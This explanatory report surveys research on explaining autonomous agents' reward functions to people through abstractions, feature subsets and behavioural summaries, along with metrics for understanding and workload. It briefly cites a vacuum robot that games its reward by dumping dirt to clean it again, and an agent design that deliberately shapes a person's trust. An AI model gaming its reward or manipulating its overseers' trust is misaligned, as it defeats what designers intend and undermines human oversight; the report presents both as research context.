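# Explaining agent reward functions through abstractions, and choosing the right abstraction for a domain and user

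## What is an agent's reward function, and why explain it to people?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that plays a game. Engineers often specify an agent's purpose with a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. The agent acts to maximise these numbers over time. People who teach the agent, work beside it or answer for what it does may need to know this rule. Because a reward function can involve trade-offs among many considerations, one line of research doesn't show people the function itself but explains it through *abstractions*, which are simpler descriptions that merge many considerations into a few.

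### A robot that carries coffee

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) work with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. A *state* is a snapshot of the scene at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the person sitting nearby. An *action* is a movement the arm can make from that state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

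In their simulation a single snapshot comes to 109 numbers, far too many for anyone to think about. The researchers boil these down to four *features*, measurable properties of a state: how far the arm's hand is from the laptop, how far it is from the person, how high it is above the table, and how upright the cup is. Each feature has a *weight*, which sets how much the reward function counts it. With those two ingredients the reward function takes a very simple form:

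R(s) = w · Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. A state's reward is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight.

In an invented example, every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the weights are 2 for distance from the laptop, 3 for distance from the person, −1 for height and 5 for an upright cup. Close to the laptop, with feature values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 1, the robot earns 0.4 + 2.4 − 0.1 + 5 = 7.7. Closer to the person, with values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 1, it earns 1.4 + 1.5 − 0.1 + 5 = 7.8. The position near the person scores slightly higher, so the robot chooses it. If the laptop's weight is wrongly set to zero, the scores become 7.3 and 6.4, and this single error makes the robot carry hot coffee close to the laptop instead.

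A real robot adds up these rewards along its whole path, so it will pass through a poor position if that leads to enough good ones. This can make it hard to see how the weights produce the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that rule is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, for ever.

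### The value alignment setting

The designer of the vacuum robot wrote down the wrong rule. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, her doctoral thesis at MIT, Sanneman (2023) points out that people, including experts, often struggle to list their objectives completely, accurately and in a form a planning program can use. The agent can instead infer the reward function from what people do, for example by watching demonstrations or asking which of two behaviours a person prefers. Developers also use the second method to tune large language models.

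Inferring a reward function from demonstrations can also go wrong. Suppose a teacher guides the coffee robot's arm by hand and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm's distance from the laptop varies. Merker and colleagues observe that one can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. In either case, the learned weight for distance from the laptop may be near zero.

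Researchers call it *value alignment* when a person and an agent work towards the same reward but only the person knows the reward function, so the agent has to work it out through interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this as a game between two players who receive identical payoffs. They mainly argue that a good teacher does more than perform the task well. For example, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee, because it doesn't show the learner where the spare beans are.

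In their office supplies example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot does not know θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, the person very slightly prefers paperclips. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, a robot that takes this as expert behaviour concludes only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person had instead made one of each, losing 0.02, and the robot had read that as near-indifference, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

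Whether a sacrifice like that is worthwhile depends on what the robot will infer from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players have a best joint strategy that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's current estimate of the reward function. A teacher who can't see that estimate therefore lacks some of the information needed to follow this strategy.

Knowing a robot's estimate of their goal can help a person work with it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a cooking task with four possible recipes. When the simulated person considered the robot's estimate of the intended recipe in choosing actions, and the robot interpreted those actions accordingly, the pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time. When the person acted as though the robot already knew the recipe, they succeeded 46% of the time.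 The simulated person had full access to the estimate, on the assumption that a real person could work it out from the robot's behaviour. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, doubt this because tracking the estimate over a long interaction may be difficult or impossible given the limits of human cognition. They propose that the agent report its estimate to the person.

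*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023), a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, gave this arrangement its name. It works as a loop. The person demonstrates, corrects or instructs, and the agent infers a reward function. The agent then explains that reward function to the person, who compares it with what they actually want and teaches the agent the parts it got wrong. While the agent estimates the person's reward function, the person also estimates the agent's version of it.

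The explanations come from *explainable AI*, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) place their method within the framework and argue that both developers and users could use such explanations to catch a flawed reward function. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) similarly treat a robot teammate as both a listener that infers a person's intentions and a speaker that explains its decisions.

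Two-way teaching is still not the norm. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) say that in the dominant methods, information flows only from the person to the agent. Besides explaining itself, the agent they propose would model the person's trust and expectations and deliberately shape them, an ability they acknowledge could also be used for harm. Transparent Value Alignment only requires the agent to give an honest account of what it has inferred so far.

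### Six ways to explain a reward function

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah sorted the available techniques for explaining reward functions into two families of three techniques each. *Feature-space* explanations describe the reward function's features and their weights, while *policy-space* explanations describe the agent's behaviour and leave the person to infer the reward function from it.

The simplest explanation in feature space is the *direct reward explanation*, which lists every feature with its weight. For the coffee robot, this list is four lines long and hard to improve on. The list stops being useful when there are forty features, or when the reader doesn't understand what the features mean.

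A *feature subset* keeps only some of the lines, typically the most important, so the person can focus on them. The omitted features still affect what the agent does, and a person who doesn't know about them will find the resulting behaviour baffling.

An *abstraction-based explanation* presents a *reward abstraction*, which combines several features into one or replaces them with a higher-level concept. For example, distance from the laptop and distance from the person might become "keeps clear of obstacles", with a single weight. The user has less to keep in mind, but can no longer tell that the robot stays farther from people than from laptops. A grouping that seems natural to the designer also may not seem natural to other people.

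The simplest policy-space technique is the *trajectory demonstration*, in which the person watches a whole path, such as the one with the highest or lowest reward. However, many different sets of weights can produce the same path. Wehner and colleagues illustrate this with a car that drives straight ahead and earns a reward of 4, which reveals very little on its own. The viewer can start to guess what the reward function penalises only after also seeing the car swerve towards the next lane and earn 2.

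*Policy summaries* show a few revealing moments of the agent's behaviour. One common rule is to choose the states where the choice of action matters most, meaning those with the largest gap in expected future reward between the best action and the worst. For the coffee robot, that might be the moment when it must choose which side of the laptop to pass. The viewer sees what the agent does at these moments, but has to guess why it does it and how it behaves the rest of the time.

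*Reward decomposition* gets closer to the reasons for an action. It splits the action's expected future reward into the part that comes from each feature, so a person can see, for instance, that the robot turned left mostly because of the laptop. But it explains only one decision at a time, and working out the overall weights from the charts for many decisions takes substantial work.

Sanneman and Shah expected feature-space techniques to do best when there are few features and people can read them, and policy-space techniques to do best when the features are unreadable or hard to translate into action. They had not yet run the experiment to test this hypothesis, which they limited to linear reward functions like the coffee robot's.

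A small study by Merker and colleagues compares one technique of each sort. Twelve people gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm that had learned too little about one feature. In the first condition, the robot asked for more demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out the path its learned reward function favoured. In the third, it displayed a sentence naming the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

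These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the explanation. The learning program gave the demonstrations extra weight on the named feature, and without that adjustment the explained demonstrations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. However, the adjustment is justified only if the teacher was attending to the right feature, and the explanation makes that reasonable to assume. It may be more telling that people who watched the robot's path often misidentified which feature was the problem, even though there were only four features and they knew all of them in advance. The explanation named only one uncertain feature, so the study offers little evidence about how to explain a whole reward function.

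### Completeness and mental workload

The *completeness* of an explanation is how much of the reward function it conveys. A direct reward explanation lists every feature and weight, so it is complete by construction, while a subset or an abstraction is less complete. A designer may still choose one of these because completeness trades off against how well people understand the explanation. Even a complete explanation doesn't guarantee that the reader will understand any of it.

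Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, define *mental workload* as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and the resources the person has available. The same list of weights can therefore be easy to absorb for someone at a desk and far too much for someone who is also supervising a second robot. They warn that when workload is too high, a person may take in only part of an explanation, or none of it.

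The earlier studies that Sanneman and colleagues survey disagree on how making an AI system more transparent affects people's workload. In some, it lowered workload because people no longer had to search for the information they needed. In others, it raised workload or made little difference. In the coffee-robot study, naming the uncertain feature left workload about the same. So whether a particular explanation overloads a particular person has to be tested.

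Still, Sanneman and Shah give three good reasons to expect trouble from a full list of weights. The most obvious is that weights only mean something in comparison with one another, and the number of comparisons grows quickly as features are added. Four features make 6 pairs, and twenty make 190.

The features may also be unintelligible to people. The coffee robot's four features are easy to understand because its designers chose them to be. If a reward function were defined on the 109 raw numbers, or on quantities that a neural network learned during training, a reader could see the whole function and still not understand what it rewards.

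The last reason applies even to short, readable lists, because a person may understand every weight and still be unable to work out what behaviour to expect. In the extreme case of the vacuum robot, the designer read a complete rule with one feature and one weight and still did not foresee the dumping. To predict what an agent will do, a reader has to solve the agent's planning problem in their head. Specialists face a version of this too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) argue that it is difficult for practitioners to judge whether a reward function is correct, even when they have specified it themselves.

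An abstraction directly reduces the number of features a person has to consider, and it makes the explanation easier to read if it uses concepts the person already uses. It is less clear that it helps people predict behaviour, because merging features can remove a distinction that a decision depends on, such as the one between a laptop and a person in the coffee robot's choice. Sanneman concluded from a series of experiments that people face a trade-off between getting direct, complete information and keeping their workload low, and that abstractions are a promising way to balance the two if they suit the domain, the context and the user.

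## What is a reward abstraction, and how is one built?

A reward abstraction consists of two rules. One turns the full description of a state into a shorter one, for example by replacing the distances from the laptop and the person with a single measure of clearance. The other estimates the reward from the shorter description alone. If g is the shortening rule and R̂ is the simpler reward function, then

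R(s) ≈ R̂(g(s))

The person sees the right-hand side, while the agent maximises the left-hand side. The less often the difference between the two sides affects something the person has to predict or decide, the better the abstraction.

### Features, states and actions

The most common kind of abstraction merges features into concepts, as in the coffee robot's "keeps clear of obstacles".

A designer can also keep the features unchanged and merge states into regions, each with a single reward. For the coffee robot, this could be a map of the table with a low-scoring zone around the laptop, another around the person, and a high score everywhere else. The designer gives each zone the average reward of its states to keep the average squared error low. Sanneman and colleagues generate groupings automatically with the information bottleneck, a method that keeps as much information about the reward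 as possible for a given level of complexity. It tends to group states with similar rewards.

Merging features always merges some states too, because the reader can no longer tell apart two states with the same clearance. But regions are more flexible because they can represent a rule like "being near the person is bad only when the cup is tilted", which no weighted sum of closeness and tilt can express. However, a reward function with more than two or three features is hard to draw as a map.

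An abstraction can also group low-level actions into steps, so that an explanation describes picking up a plate rather than a long series of joint movements. The reward function keeps all its features, but the person has far fewer decisions to understand.

### Grouping features by hand

The simplest way to build an abstraction is to ask someone who knows the domain which features belong together. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared abstractions with other explanations, and Sanneman and colleagues describe the abstractions it used as hand-crafted groupings of related features. The designer turns the full list of features and weights into a shorter list of named groups.

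Take an invented rescue robot with this reward function:

R = 10v + 6m − 2f − 3d

Here v is the number of victims the robot reaches, m is the number of medical kits it delivers, f is the fuel it uses and d is the damage it does. A designer might add v and m to get "help given", and add f and d to get "losses". The reader then has one pair of weights to compare instead of six.

The designer still has to choose the two weights. Sanneman and Shah planned in 2021 to define the concepts in advance and fit their weights by regression. This takes four steps:

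1. Collect a sample of states.
2. Calculate the true reward of each state.
3. Calculate the value of each concept in each state.
4. Find the concept weights that make the average squared error as small as possible.

If the four original features vary independently and have equal variance, the weight of each group is just the average of its members' weights. That gives 8 for help and −2.5 for cost:

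R̂ = 8(v + m) − 2.5(f + d)

Suppose the robot can either reach two victims or deliver three kits, with no penalty for either. Under the true reward function, the two victims are worth 20 in total and the three kits 18, so the robot goes to the victims. Under the abstraction, the victims are worth 16 and the kits 24. Someone who relied on the explanation would expect the robot to deliver the kits, and might conclude that it had malfunctioned when it went to the victims instead.

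Rewriting the original reward function shows exactly what went missing:

R = 8(v + m) − 2.5(f + d) + 2(v − m) + 0.5(f − d)

The abstraction keeps the sums but drops the two differences at the end. The dropped part is worth +4 for the two victims and −6 for the three kits, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

Merging would lose nothing if victims and kits had the same weight. It would also be harmless if the robot always delivered exactly one kit to each victim, because v − m would always be zero. If the loss is the same for every option, it cancels out when the options are compared. For example, if one of two routes to the same victims uses one more unit of fuel and does one more unit of damage than the other, the abstraction gets the gap between the routes exactly right, at 5.

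The abstraction often ranks options correctly even when the loss differs between them. If two routes to the same victims do equal damage but use different amounts of fuel, it favours the right one but exaggerates how much the fuel matters. At equal cost, it ranks the options wrongly only if the robot would gain more than one kit but fewer than five thirds of a kit for each victim it gave up. Three kits for two victims is in that range, so the abstraction wrongly favours the kits. If the robot would instead gain four kits for two victims, the abstraction is right to favour the kits, which are worth 24 compared with 20 for the victims.

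Under the same assumptions about the features, the abstraction accounts for about 94% of the variance in the reward, but it still leads to the wrong answer to a basic question about the robot's priorities. A designer who checks only the average error could easily miss this, so it makes sense to also test an abstraction on the particular choices its users will need to predict.

The choice of groups matters much more than the number of groups. When two independent features have equal variance, merging them loses that variance times half the squared difference between their weights. The weights on victims and kits differ by 4, so merging them loses 8 of the 149 units of variance. If the designer instead merged victims with damage and kits with fuel, the reader would still see two lines, but the abstraction would lose about 78% of the variance.

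So it is mathematically better to merge features with similar weights, but people prefer to merge those with similar meanings. The two criteria can conflict, as they do for the laptop and the person in the coffee robot example.

The fitted weights also depend on the sample. If the number of kits had three times the variance of the number of victims, the regression would give help a weight of 7 instead of 8, even with the same reward function and concepts. The designer should therefore sample the situations the user is likely to encounter.

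### Dropping features instead of merging them

For the rescue robot, a feature subset of the same length might keep v and m, with their true weights of 10 and 6, and omit fuel and damage. The table compares the scores each explanation implies.

| Outcome | True reward | Merged: help and cost | Subset: victims and kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two victims, no cost | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Three kits, no cost | 18 | 24 | 18 |
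| One victim, four units of damage | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| Robot stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subset gets the choice between victims and kits right because it keeps them distinct. But it doesn't show that the robot would rather stay where it is than reach one victim and do four units of damage. The abstraction gets this right, though it matches exactly at −2 only because the errors in the two groups happen to cancel. The reader still learns from it that cost counts against the robot's actions.

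On average the subset is slightly worse, losing about 9% of the variance compared with 6% for the abstraction. I don't expect that difference to determine which one a designer should use. Someone choosing between sending kits and sending a rescue team needs the subset, while someone approving risky missions needs to know about damage.

Research on automated planning uses "abstraction" to mean something closer to leaving details out. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) defines it as removing details from a planning problem so that it has fewer constraints. Suppose a user asks why a delivery plan uses one truck and not another. If the plans for the two trucks are equally good once the planner ignores a bridge's weight limit, then the weight limit explains the difference in quality.

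Krarup and colleagues asked 20 people to explain differences like this in four planning problems and found that the explanations corresponded to abstractions. The researchers identified the reason each person gave, removed the matching property from a formal model of the problem and checked whether the difference between the plans disappeared. This supports reward abstractions less than it seems to, because participants didn't have to merge anything, and an answer could count as an abstraction if the person simply blamed a particular constraint.

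### Finding concepts that people recognise

Regression can only assign weights to concepts that someone has already defined. A designer can define them in a minute when there are four features, but with thousands it's a serious task. Sanneman and Shah based their plan for this step on two earlier methods for connecting an AI system's inputs to a user's own concepts.

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a method for building concepts from data such as health records, where each feature counts how often a particular code appears. A clinician thinks in concepts such as "this patient has anxiety", but the record contains separate codes for diagnoses and drugs. The user starts each concept with a single feature, such as a diagnosis of generalised anxiety. The program then suggests further features one at a time, and the user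 accepts or rejects each.

The program chooses which feature to suggest by estimating how much each feature would improve its predictions and how likely the user is to accept it. The second estimate depends on whether the user has accepted other features that tend to occur in the same records. After each acceptance, the program refits a logistic regression, which gives every concept a weight. The user might accept the drug lorazepam as part of "anxiety" but reject insomnia, even if including insomnia would make the predictions more accurate. The program always follows the user's decision, so it finds the most predictive concepts it can among those that make sense to the user.

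Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method with simulated users. It learned the intended concepts with much less feedback than methods that ask people to label whole records, and it predicted about as well. However, they built it to sort cases into two classes, so it would need some changes to model a reward function. Its concepts are either present or absent, so "help given" would have the same value whether the rescue robot reached one victim or ten. A designer would have to replace such concepts with counts or sums, and use linear regression instead of logistic regression.

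*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts from facts that users name, such as "there is a skull on the left" in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For each fact, users supply examples of states where it is true and states where it is false, and the system trains a classifier to recognise it. The system can then describe any state as a list of the facts that are true in it, even if the system's internal representation is unreadable.

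They use these concepts to explain costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In their example, the agent plans to jump over a skull and reach a key at a total cost of 20, and the user asks why it doesn't attack the skull instead. The system replays the user's alternative and samples states near it. For each action, it looks for a small set of concepts whose presence guarantees a minimum cost, starting with one concept per action and allowing more if necessary. It stops when the minimum costs of the alternative's actions add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. The user then learns that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

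If no combination of concepts is enough, the system reports that the list of concepts is incomplete. Regression lacks this safeguard because it always returns weights, however badly the concepts fit, so the designer has to notice the large error.

A guaranteed minimum also has different drawbacks from an average. For the rescue robot, two units of help would be worth at least 12 and three units at least 18. Adding maximums gives ranges of 12 to 20 and 18 to 30. Because these ranges overlap, a reader can see that the amount of help alone doesn't decide which option is better, which isn't visible from the single weight of 8. But the ranges take longer to read and leave many comparisons undecided.

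Sreedharan and colleagues accept any fact about a state as a concept if the user thinks it could matter. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) is stricter. For agents that make a sequence of decisions, it requires a concept to come from human knowledge of the domain, relate to the agent's goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "a higher expected score" fails because it describes the program's calculations rather than the game, and "knight on A4" fails because it doesn't relate to winning. "King safety" meets all three requirements.

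Their system learns to match situations with explanations. Experts first label examples from a game with the relevant concepts and use fixed templates to turn those concepts into sentences. The system trains a model on pairs of game situations and sentences, placing matching pairs close together in a shared mathematical space and mismatched pairs far apart. When the agent makes a move, the system retrieves the sentence closest to that move.

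The same model also helps train the agent. When a move matches a concept, the agent receives an extra reward, whose size the designers set separately. In Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, these rewards helped agents learn about as well as expert-designed ones did, and people who saw the explanations performed significantly better at the task. The explanations cover individual moves, but because each concept has its own extra reward, a list of the concepts and their rewards would also describe that part of the reward function.

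Das and colleagues shorten long explanations in two ways, which correspond to dropping and merging. Suppose the Lunar Lander agent fires its left engine because this moves it towards the centre, slows it down and reduces its tilt. *Information filtering* removes the reasons that don't immediately affect the landing, so the user might hear only about position and tilt. *Temporal grouping* combines several moves into one, as in "for the next four steps, alternate the left and right engines to reduce tilt". Experts set the filtering thresholds by hand after studying the agent's behaviour.

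### Merging actions into steps

Temporal grouping merges actions after the agent has chosen them. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead build the merging into the agent, so that it chooses only between meaningful steps. They do this because explanations of small movements are ambiguous. If several objects are to the left of a robot's gripper, "move left" could be the start of an attempt to pick up any of them.

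In the simulated grasping task, an action is a ready-made movement, such as picking something up, and a place to do it. The input is an image of the table with depth information, and each pixel corresponds to a possible place. The reward has two parts. The shape part is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and the colour part increases in rainbow order from red to purple. For each part, a separate neural network estimates the future reward of acting at every pixel. The robot adds the two estimates and acts where the total is highest.

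This combines abstract actions with reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward of a decision into its sources. In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube with an estimated total of 1.073 (0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape) over a red cube with 0.762 (0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape). The blue cube's advantage of 0.540 on colour outweighed its disadvantage of 0.229 on shape. Lu and colleagues present such figures in bar charts, in templated sentences, or through a language model that can answer follow-up questions.

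One weakness of the bar chart is that it doesn't show whether the gap of 0.229 comes from the networks' predictions of later rewards or from errors in their estimates. The gap can't come from the immediate reward for shape, which is the same for both objects because both are cubes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are only as reliable as what the agent has learned.

Splitting the reward did not make the robot worse at its job: it chose correctly in about 91% of cases, compared with 88% for a version trained on the combined reward. But Lu and colleagues only illustrated the explanations with examples and didn't test them on users. They also abstracted only the actions, so with twenty sources of reward, each step would come with twenty bars, and the designer would have to merge features as well.

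### Language models that propose features

All these methods depend on people to supply concepts, labels or templates. Several research groups have used large language models to do part of this work, because the models contain a lot of common knowledge about what matters for which tasks. These groups mostly want robots to learn from fewer demonstrations, so the abstractions are for the robot rather than a human reader.

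*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) introduces a method that turns a camera image into a list of objects and their properties, uses a language model to select the ones that matter for the user's instruction, and produces a new image that shows only those. If the instruction is "bring me a fruit", the new image keeps the orange and leaves out everything else on the table. The robot then learns to imitate demonstrations using the simplified images.

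Eighteen people also chose the relevant features by hand, from a list of 29 objects and 81 colours and textures. They took significantly less time when they started from the language model's suggestions than when they started from nothing, and robots trained with the model's choices did about as well as those trained with the human choices. In this report's terms, though, the result is a subset, because the language model selects which features to keep and doesn't merge any. The robot also copies actions directly without learning a reward function, so there are no reward weights to explain.

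An instruction often leaves out things the user cares about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who throws away a can but takes a different route when electronics are nearby. The language model receives descriptions of the two scenes and the information that the person's behaviour changed for a reason the instruction doesn't mention. It proposes possible preferences, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each. If no preference stands out, the robot asks the person. The language model then uses the preference to decide which objects belong in the abstraction, so the same instruction can lead to different abstractions for different people.

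The closest of these methods to a readable reward abstraction is ALGAE, from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. It learns a weighted sum of named features, the same form as the coffee robot's reward function, by repeating a cycle:

1. The robot works out the best path under its current reward function.
2. A language model compares this path with a human demonstration and names one missing feature that would explain the difference.
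3. The language model writes code that calculates the feature from the raw state.
4. The robot fits new weights to the demonstrations, and the cycle repeats until its path is close enough to the human's.

In one simulation, the raw state was a list of 97 numbers describing a robot arm and the objects around it. A feature such as "horizontal distance from the laptop" combines several of those numbers into one quantity that a person can understand. ALGAE therefore merges raw measurements into features, but it doesn't merge those features into broader concepts.

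Comparing the robot's path with the demonstration was important. When Peng and colleagues instead asked the language model for all the relevant features at once, it tended to add many irrelevant ones. They then moved the laptop and scored the robot's path from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). ALGAE scored 0.93, compared with 0.54 when the language model proposed all the features at once and 0.61 when it proposed the weights too. But when the robot had to keep its distance from a person who had moved, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as when the language model chose everything.

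For the stopping rule, the researchers used the true features to decide whether the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration, but a real robot wouldn't have those features. They suggest that a human user could make this judgement instead. The method also works only if the user's concerns are among those the language model would generate.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a language model picks the wrong features. In the paper, a robot arm carries a mug past a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. For each instruction, the language model marks which numbers matter. Deleting the unmarked numbers would leave the robot unable to recover any that the model wrongly left out.

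Hwang and colleagues instead keep all 19 numbers and penalise the learned reward function if its output changes when they add random noise to a number marked irrelevant. The robot can still use that number if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters. When the language model supplied the marks, this method still performed well, while deletion performed poorly. On average, a standard method that used the instructions without the marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach similar performance.

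A soft penalty is a sensible way for a robot to handle mistakes, but the resulting reward function is hard to turn into an explanation because it is a neural network that may depend slightly on every number. The marks are readable, but an explanation based on them would include the language model's errors. When instructions were clear, the language model (GPT-4o, released in 2024) found every number that mattered, but about 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. When instructions were vague, such as "stay away" without saying from what, that figure rose to 47%, and the model missed about 9% of the numbers that mattered. Asking a second model to clarify the instruction by looking at the demonstration reduced the share of irrelevant numbers to about 30%, but slightly increased the share of relevant numbers missed.

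## How are understanding and workload measured?

To judge an explanation, researchers need to know how much of it a person understood and how much effort that took. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, already measure what operators know about a situation by questioning them at several points during a task. This works well for concrete facts, such as the height of a robot's arm. Sanneman and colleagues observe that it is less clear how to question someone about something as abstract as a reward function.

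Sanneman and Shah found no standard test of understanding when they planned their comparison of explanations in 2021, so they proposed using four tests together. Free response and feature sub-selection test what people know about the features and weights. Preference elicitation and best demonstration test whether people can recognise or produce the behaviour the reward function favours.

### Questions about features

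In the *free response* test, participants describe in their own words how they think the robot makes decisions. Researchers turn each answer into a list of features and a list of comparisons, such as "A matters more than B". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) had already used open questions like this in a study of how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Free response gives participants no hints, but they may know about a feature and not think to mention it.

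In *feature sub-selection*, participants see a list of possible features, only some of which the robot uses. They pick the ones they think are relevant and give each a weight.

Sanneman and Shah score both tests the same way. They count the items that appear in both the person's answer and the truth, then divide by the number of distinct items in either. Suppose the robot uses features A, B and C, in that order of importance, and a participant picks A, B and an irrelevant feature D, also in that order. The answer and the truth each contain three features and three comparisons. They share A, B and "A above B", which is three items out of nine, so the score is 0.33. Picking one wrong feature lowers the score sharply because it also makes two comparisons wrong.

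Sanneman and colleagues later used a simpler test in which participants are given the right features and only have to rank them by importance. If W_H is the set of pairwise comparisons in the person's ranking and W_T is the set in the true ranking, the *feature ranking score* is:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_T| / |W_H ∪ W_T|

If the true order is A, B, C, the true comparisons are A above B, A above C and B above C. A person who answers A, C, B gets the first two right but puts C above B. The two orders together contain four distinct comparisons and share two of them, so the score is 0.5.

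This is less impressive than it sounds, because random orderings of three features score 0.4 on average. Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is easier to interpret. When there are no ties, it is the number of matched pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Random orderings average zero, a complete reversal scores −1, and the answer A, C, B scores 0.33.

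Neither measure accounts for how far apart the weights are. The rescue robot from the previous section gives each victim a weight of 10 and each medical kit a weight of 6. Someone who thinks a kit is worth 7 can still rank every feature correctly, but will wrongly expect the robot to deliver three kits (21) rather than go to two victims (20). The feature ranking score also compares only the size of the weights and ignores their sign, so a person could get full marks while believing that the robot tries to cause damage.

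When an explanation uses an abstraction, a low score can mean either that the explanation left something out or that the reader didn't understand it. The rescue robot's two-group abstraction shows that victims and kits matter more than fuel and damage, which settles four of the six comparisons. A reader who understands this perfectly still has to guess the other two, and will score about 0.73 on average. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by also asking participants to rank the groups.

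### Questions about behaviour

*Preference elicitation* is a multiple-choice test in which participants see several paths and choose the one they think is best under the robot's reward function. Their score is the fraction of questions they answer correctly. With two paths per question, guessing scores 0.5 on average.

In the *best demonstration* test, participants produce the best path themselves. Researchers then calculate how much reward that path earns under the true reward function. The version that Sanneman and colleagues used in 2023 is:

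BD = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

Here R_best and R_worst are the rewards of the best and worst possible paths, and R_person is the reward of the participant's path. If the best path earns 10, the worst earns −10 and the participant's earns 5, the participant falls short by 5 out of a possible 20, so the *best demonstration score* is 0.75.

Sanneman and Shah's 2021 formula divided the shortfall by R_best alone, which gives 0.5 in this example. That causes trouble when rewards can be negative:

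| Case | Best | Worst | Person | 2021 score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | −10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Person picks the worst path | 10 | −10 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| Every path loses points | −2 | −10 | −4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Original example, 100 points added to every path | 110 | 90 | 105 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

When every path loses points, the 2021 formula gives an imperfect path a score of 2, although a perfect path scores 1. Adding 100 points to every path doesn't change which path is best, but it nearly doubles the 2021 score. If the best path earns zero, the 2021 score is undefined. The later formula avoids these problems and stays between 0 and 1 as long as some paths are better than others.

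It does require researchers to find the worst possible path, which Sanneman and colleagues assume is possible for tasks of limited length. The score also depends heavily on how bad that path is. If the worst path in the original example earned −990, the same participant would score 0.995. A score of 0.9 in one task therefore doesn't necessarily show better understanding than 0.7 in another.

### Do the tests measure the same thing?

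In 2021, Sanneman and Shah planned to measure overall understanding by adding the four scores with equal weight. This total is hard to interpret if the tests measure different things.

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined four measures of how similar a person's reward function is to an agent's. Researchers can use such measures to check how well an agent has learned what a person wants, or how well a person has understood an agent. Sanneman and Shah tested the four measures in an experiment with human participants and then ran a factor analysis.

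Factor analysis starts from the correlations between scores. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, a single underlying ability might explain both results. The analysis identifies a small number of these underlying quantities, called factors, and calculates each test's *loading* on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related.

Sanneman reports in her thesis that the analysis found two factors. *Feature alignment* is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment* is how similar the resulting behaviour is. The behaviour tests had weaker loadings, probably because participants also had to turn a reward function into a plan.

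Reporting the two kinds of score separately is useful because people with the same total can need different help. Someone who scores 1 on feature ranking and 0.5 on best demonstration knows which features matter most in the robot's reward function and may benefit from seeing the robot act. Someone with the opposite scores needs a clearer explanation of the weights.

We can't tell from the factor analysis whether people with high scores are better at teaching or supervising a robot. Researchers would have to measure the teaching or supervision directly.

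### Measuring mental workload

Sanneman and colleagues measured workload with the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX), a widely used questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration.

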